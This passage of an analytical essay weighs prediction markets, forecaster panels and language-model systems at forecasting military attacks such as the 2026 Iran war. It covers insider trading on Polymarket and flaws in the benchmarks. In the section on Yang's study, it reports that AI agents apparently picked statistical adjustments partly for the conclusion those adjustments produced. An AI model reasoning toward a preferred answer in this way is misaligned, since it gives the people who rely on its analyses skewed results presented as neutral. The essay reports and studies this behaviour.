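The sample is also far from random. Forecasters ask about an attack when one looks possible, and they are more likely to revisit a question if the attack happened. Someone who had answered 2% to all six questions would have scored 0.48 or 0.64, much worse than Sentinel or the market, but would have done very well on the many quiet disputes that nobody asked about.

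The record also doesn't show whether Sentinel's panel is better than the market. In early December, the panel's forecast of Maduro's exit was 45% and the market's was 38.5%, so his exit favours Sentinel by only 1.17 to 1.

### What a market price measures

A share on Polymarket pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 35 cents is roughly a 35% forecast. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading against it if they are right, and those trades move the price. A panel of forecasters has no such automatic correction, but its members can explain their reasons.

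During the IARPA tournaments, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities. The market was more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But teams' stated probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result.

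Market prices are least reliable for very unlikely events. Orrery's *US strike on Cuba by December 31?*, a page that tracks Polymarket contracts, also listed one on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. A "yes" share cost 4 cents with about eight months to go. A trader who was certain it would not happen could have bought a "no" share for 96 cents and received a dollar at the end of the year, a return of about 4%. That is hardly worth the trouble and the risk of leaving money on the site, so few people have a reason to push the price lower. A 4-cent price on a nuclear attack by the end of the year could likewise reflect a probability of 3% or almost zero.

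Some markets also have too little trading to correct a mistake. The Cuban contract on the same page stood at 37 cents, but traders had exchanged only $1,800 in the previous 24 hours. The price repeatedly jumped by about five cents within an hour and ended up at 37 or 38 cents each time. That looks more like a price moving between what buyers offered and what sellers asked than a response to news. By contrast, the contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 drew about $90 million, according to the Israeli business site Calcalist.

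A market price also reflects how traders expect the market to apply its own rules. The disputed contract on a "permanent" peace deal with Iran had a deadline of June 15, 2026. Pakistan's prime minister announced an agreement on June 14, and the price jumped from 12% to over 80% within six hours. After three days of argument, the contract paid out as a yes. Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) reports that the two countries were fighting again before the end of the month. A forecaster who gave a lasting peace a 5% chance and bet against the contract would have lost the bet even though the peace did not last.

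Panels have the same problem, but they can choose stricter questions. Sentinel asked whether shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would recover to half its pre-war level, which required a seven-day average above 52 ships. More than 60 ships passed through on June 24, but one day above the threshold wasn't enough. Other questions leave more room for argument. On April 20, Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that the panel saw a 20% chance that hostilities between the United States and Iran would still be going on at the midterms. The strikes on Qeshm suggest that they were, but the two sides had been under a ceasefire for part of the time since April.

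### Trading in the hour before the war

Markets differ from panels mainly in that people who know about an attack in advance can profit from it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on a Saturday, when most financial markets were closed but Polymarket was open. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, traders bet large sums on an imminent attack. The first strikes came at 06:15.

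*伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元* (杨, 2026), an article in Chinese, reports a Bloomberg analysis that flagged $45 million of suspicious bets related to the Iran war. Eight accounts bet within minutes of each other that a strike would happen by February 28. They did so hours before news of the first strike and made more than $520,000. Accounts of this kind were typically no more than a day old, bought shares at 12 to 36 cents, and bet about $40,000 at a time, compared with about $40 for an ordinary account.

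Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, identified at least six accounts that made about $1 million from the same contract, Calcalist reports. All six were new in February, and most had bet only on the timing of the attack. One first lost money betting on an earlier date, then put $26,513 on February 28 and made more than $174,000. Those figures imply an average price of about 13 cents. The losing bet could mean that the owner knew about the plan but not the date, or was guessing and eventually got lucky.

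People placed similar bets before other attacks, including the raid that captured Maduro. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* describes an account that began betting on an American strike on Iran about ten hours before the June 2025 bombing and staked nearly $9,000.

Winning bets alone are weak evidence of inside information. If hundreds of new accounts bet on different dates at 13 cents each, about one in eight would win by luck, and an analyst who looked only at the winners would find a suspicious group every time. According to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026), one set of suspected accounts won 98% of its bets on the war. That would be very surprising in a random sample of accounts, but less so if the accounts were suspected partly because they won. A fair test would have to include accounts that placed similar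 bets and lost, just as a fair list of military build-ups would have to include those that didn't end in war.

The surge in the last hour is harder to explain as luck, because a lot of money came in at the right moment, but some of that money may have come from people who noticed unusual military flights.

Insider trading happens on these markets. US authorities have charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. Polymarket has referred nearly 100 accounts to law enforcement and says its referrals contributed to the first two American convictions for insider trading on a prediction market. Quartz reports that Polymarket's rival Kalshi bans markets on war.

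Insiders make prices more accurate, but often too late to help anyone else. A government that saw the price jump at 05:30 on February 28 would have had 45 minutes to act. Informed bets placed earlier may not move the price. One account, created two hours before its first trade, began buying shares in the peace deal on June 2, when the price was 14%. It made its last purchase on June 13, and the price was only 12% just before the announcement the next day.

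A fair comparison between a market and a panel has to use forecasts from the same moment. If the market is scored on its price an hour before an attack and the panel on its forecast from the previous Monday, the market may score better because someone with access to secret orders has traded on them.

A forecaster who wants to use a sudden surge as a warning sign needs to know how often similar surges were false alarms. That rate may change once governments start watching the markets. In a market as thin as the Cuban one, a government might be able to fake a warning with a few thousand dollars, which would be a much cheaper way to make a threat than sending an aircraft carrier.

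## How well do language models forecast such decisions?

Panels and markets mostly forecast attacks that already look possible, because people have limited time and money. A program built on a language model could also cover the quiet disputes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that answers a question in one to eight minutes. Running it five times on each of 400 questions cost about $250, so five runs for each of 50 leaders would cost about $30.

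### How a forecasting system works

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, so a forecasting system lets the model search for newer information. Murphy's program first gives the model a prior, or starting probability. This is the market price if there is one, or, for questions generated from databases, how often similar questions have resolved yes. The model then searches the web, reads what it finds, and writes a new probability with the evidence for and against. It takes up to ten steps, and the program averages the answers from five runs.

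One test question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run the model began at 50%. After its first search it compared the case with other attempts to rename places, put the base rate below 1%, and lowered its forecast to 5%. It then read that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and raised its forecast to 65%. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of 35, so the model had in effect dropped its first reference class. Just before submitting, it considered that the site's maps were fixed images that could take years to update, and lowered its forecast to 28%. The name did not appear. The other four runs did not consider how long the maps might take to update, and the average forecast across all five runs was 57%.

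Averaging the five runs reduces the effect of chance differences in the articles they find. But all five use the same model, so they can make the same mistake.

Murphy also tried updating the forecasts with Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated how typical that result would be if the event were coming and if it were not, and the program multiplied the odds by the ratio of the two ratings. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.117, worse than the 0.088 achieved when the model stated its new probability directly. Even the best version had to shrink the evidence heavily, counting a likelihood ratio of 10 as only 2.2. One likely reason is that search results often repeat the same news.

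The program doesn't let the model submit a probability below 2%, which is a drawback for rare decisions. That floor has the same faults as the 5% rule of thumb for decisions that depend on one person.

### Level with superforecasters, with help from the market

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that ranks language models against people. According to Epoch AI, its questions are about events whose outcomes are still unknown, and they come from prediction markets and databases such as ACLED, which counts armed clashes, riots and protests.

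In April 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast was still clearly more accurate than every AI system's. By July the best systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The remaining gap between the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI was small enough to be due to chance. The systems caught up a few months earlier than the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected. That earlier post also noted that the superforecasters and the latest models had answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

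Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in mid-2026 that the very best professionals still led AI systems, with 36 points to about 31 on another scale, and expected parity in about six months. As of late 2026, the best systems are probably roughly level with superforecasters on ordinary questions.

It is less clear how much of this is the systems' own forecasting, because they can see the market price on questions that come from markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but other evidence supports its point. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that none had beaten the market price after allowing for luck across so many tests.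 The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest. Murphy's program also scored better than the price, but by a margin that could be chance.

Matching the market is still useful when a market exists, but a system that mostly copies prices has no prices to use in a quiet dispute that nobody bets on.

### Conflict questions that reward saying no

Murphy's sample included 40 ForecastBench questions based on ACLED data. Half were about whether some kind of violence or unrest in a country would rise above its recent average, and 5 of those 20 resolved yes. The other 20, none of which resolved yes, were about tenfold increases, such as whether deaths in Finland over 30 days would exceed ten times the sum of one and the usual monthly number.

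The table shows what someone would have scored without reading any news.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 0% every time | 0.125 |
| 12.5% every time | 0.109 |
| 0% for tenfold spikes, 25% for the rest | 0.094 |

The last forecaster uses only how often each type of question comes true. In earlier ForecastBench questions, those rates were 0% and 23%, and using them as forecasts would have scored the same 0.094. On the spike questions alone, always forecasting 0% earns a perfect score. A system can therefore look very good at forecasting conflict by giving low probabilities for places like Finland, and the score doesn't measure whether it would predict a war.

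### Five models and the war on Iran

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on harder cases in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, 2026, and gave the models the news published before each one. Each model answered 42 yes-or-no questions once, giving a probability for each. The war began after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training.

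The score is 1 minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and a model that always forecasts 50% scores 0.5.

| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | 0.74 |
| Crossing escalation thresholds | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signalling | 7 | 0.67 |

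Li and colleagues conclude that the models were better at tracing economic effects than at judging ambiguous intentions. That is plausible, but the differences are small given how few questions there were. On average, the models gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done by the study's cutoff. Leaving out that question alone raises the score for escalation thresholds from 0.67 to 0.72.

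This score also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, against 0.73 to 0.75 for the others, which may be partly because it gave less extreme probabilities. Li and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models.

On February 27, the day before the war, the models gave an average chance of 81% that the United States would strike Iran. Four days earlier, Sentinel's panel had given a 79% chance of a strike by the end of June. The articles the models read contained other people's forecasts, which may have improved their own. One model's answer about Iranian retaliation quoted a source who put the chance of military action at 90%.

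When asked separately, the same models gave a 52% chance that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. The two outcomes aren't exact opposites, but 81% and 52% are hard to reconcile. The models may have the same bias as the NATO officials in Friedman's survey, who overestimated the probability of whichever statement they saw.

One of the highest scores, 0.91, was for the question of whether nuclear weapons could be used in the war. This score means the models' average estimate for nuclear use was 9%, and two models estimated 15%. The record since 1945 suggests about 1% a year for the whole world, so 9% looks much too high for a war against a country with no nuclear weapons. The wording may partly explain this, because "could" encourages higher estimates and the question had no deadline.

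### The same data under different names

People can pick a reference class that gives the answer they want, and AI systems may do something similar with evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents an invented dataset about an attack in 2028, with 31 historical analogues, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. The agents, which write and run their own analyses, had to estimate the attacker's chance of decisive success and say whether it was above 50%.

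Yang labelled the two sides China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states, and kept the numbers the same. The true probability was 58%, but the agents had to decide how much weight to give each source, and their choices could put the answer above or below 50%.

Before the experiment, all four agents had rated a Turkish success against Cyprus as more likely than a Chinese success against Taiwan. Given the same data, they also generally gave Turkey a higher chance than China and were more likely to answer yes for Turkey, though GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers did not change with the label.

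Yang did not show that the labels changed which conflict records the agents relied on. The evidence for selective use of data comes mainly from a medical task, in which the agents judged whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure did cause cancer in the data, but adjusting for two measurements taken after the exposure hid the harm. GLM-5.2 mistakenly made this adjustment in its final analysis in 72% of runs when the exposure was a COVID-19 vaccine and in 40% when it was alcohol. Yang then built data in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. With these data, GLM-5.2 made the adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. It seems to have chosen its method partly for the result it gave. Yang found weaker signs of this in the conflict task.

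A forecaster can reasonably believe that Taiwan would be harder to conquer than Cyprus. But an analyst who doesn't know that the agent's estimate already reflects this belief may lower the estimate because Taiwan is hard to invade, and so count the same belief twice. Running the analysis with and without the countries' names would show how much the names affect the estimate. Clearer instructions also help. In the medical task, they cut the gap between how often GLM-5.2 answered yes for alcohol and for the vaccine from 88 percentage points to 54.

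Yang's question was also about whether an attack would succeed. An agent that answered it perfectly would still have to judge whether the leader expected success and would order the attack.

### Tests that give away the answer

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is on past events, but the model may have read about the outcomes in training. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found that models did 147% better, on average, at predicting stock trends from before their training cutoffs than later ones. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably solve this problem.

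Even when a test uses only events after the cutoff, a search can turn up articles written after the forecast date, or older pages that someone has since updated. Tan and colleagues had 47 specialists check 500 tasks and found that automated search had let in later information in 8.6% of them. Having two models check each item's date and accuracy cut this to 1.6%.

Even a low rate of flagged search results can affect many forecasts, because each forecast draws on several results. After Murphy's program had filtered its results, a second model flagged only 1.5% of those that remained, but 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one flagged result.

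The Iran study seems to have had a leak of this kind. One question, set on February 28, was whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95%, citing Iranian missile attacks on American bases that had already happened. It also mentioned Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment Li and colleagues date to March 3. Some of the articles had probably changed after publication.

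Leaked outcomes distort tests of rare decisions the most, because a few events determine the score. If 3 of 100 disputes end in an attack, a model that has memorized those three will seem far better at forecasting than it is.

A fair test would select disputes by a rule set in advance, such as including every pair of hostile neighbours, so that it also covers disputes in which no attack occurs. Each question would define the attack and give a deadline, and the model would answer before anyone knew the outcome. The model would not see market prices and could give probabilities as low as 0.1%. Its Brier or logarithmic score would have to beat the score from forecasting the base rate every time.

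Such a test would be slow. It would take about 230 questions to tell a forecaster who gives 3% probabilities from one who gives 1%. Even with one question a year about each of 50 leaders, that would take nearly five years, and companies replace their models within months.

A model trained only on old text could instead forecast decades of decisions it had never read about. Murphy mentions one called Talkie, whose training data end in 1930, but it is too small to reason well or use search tools.
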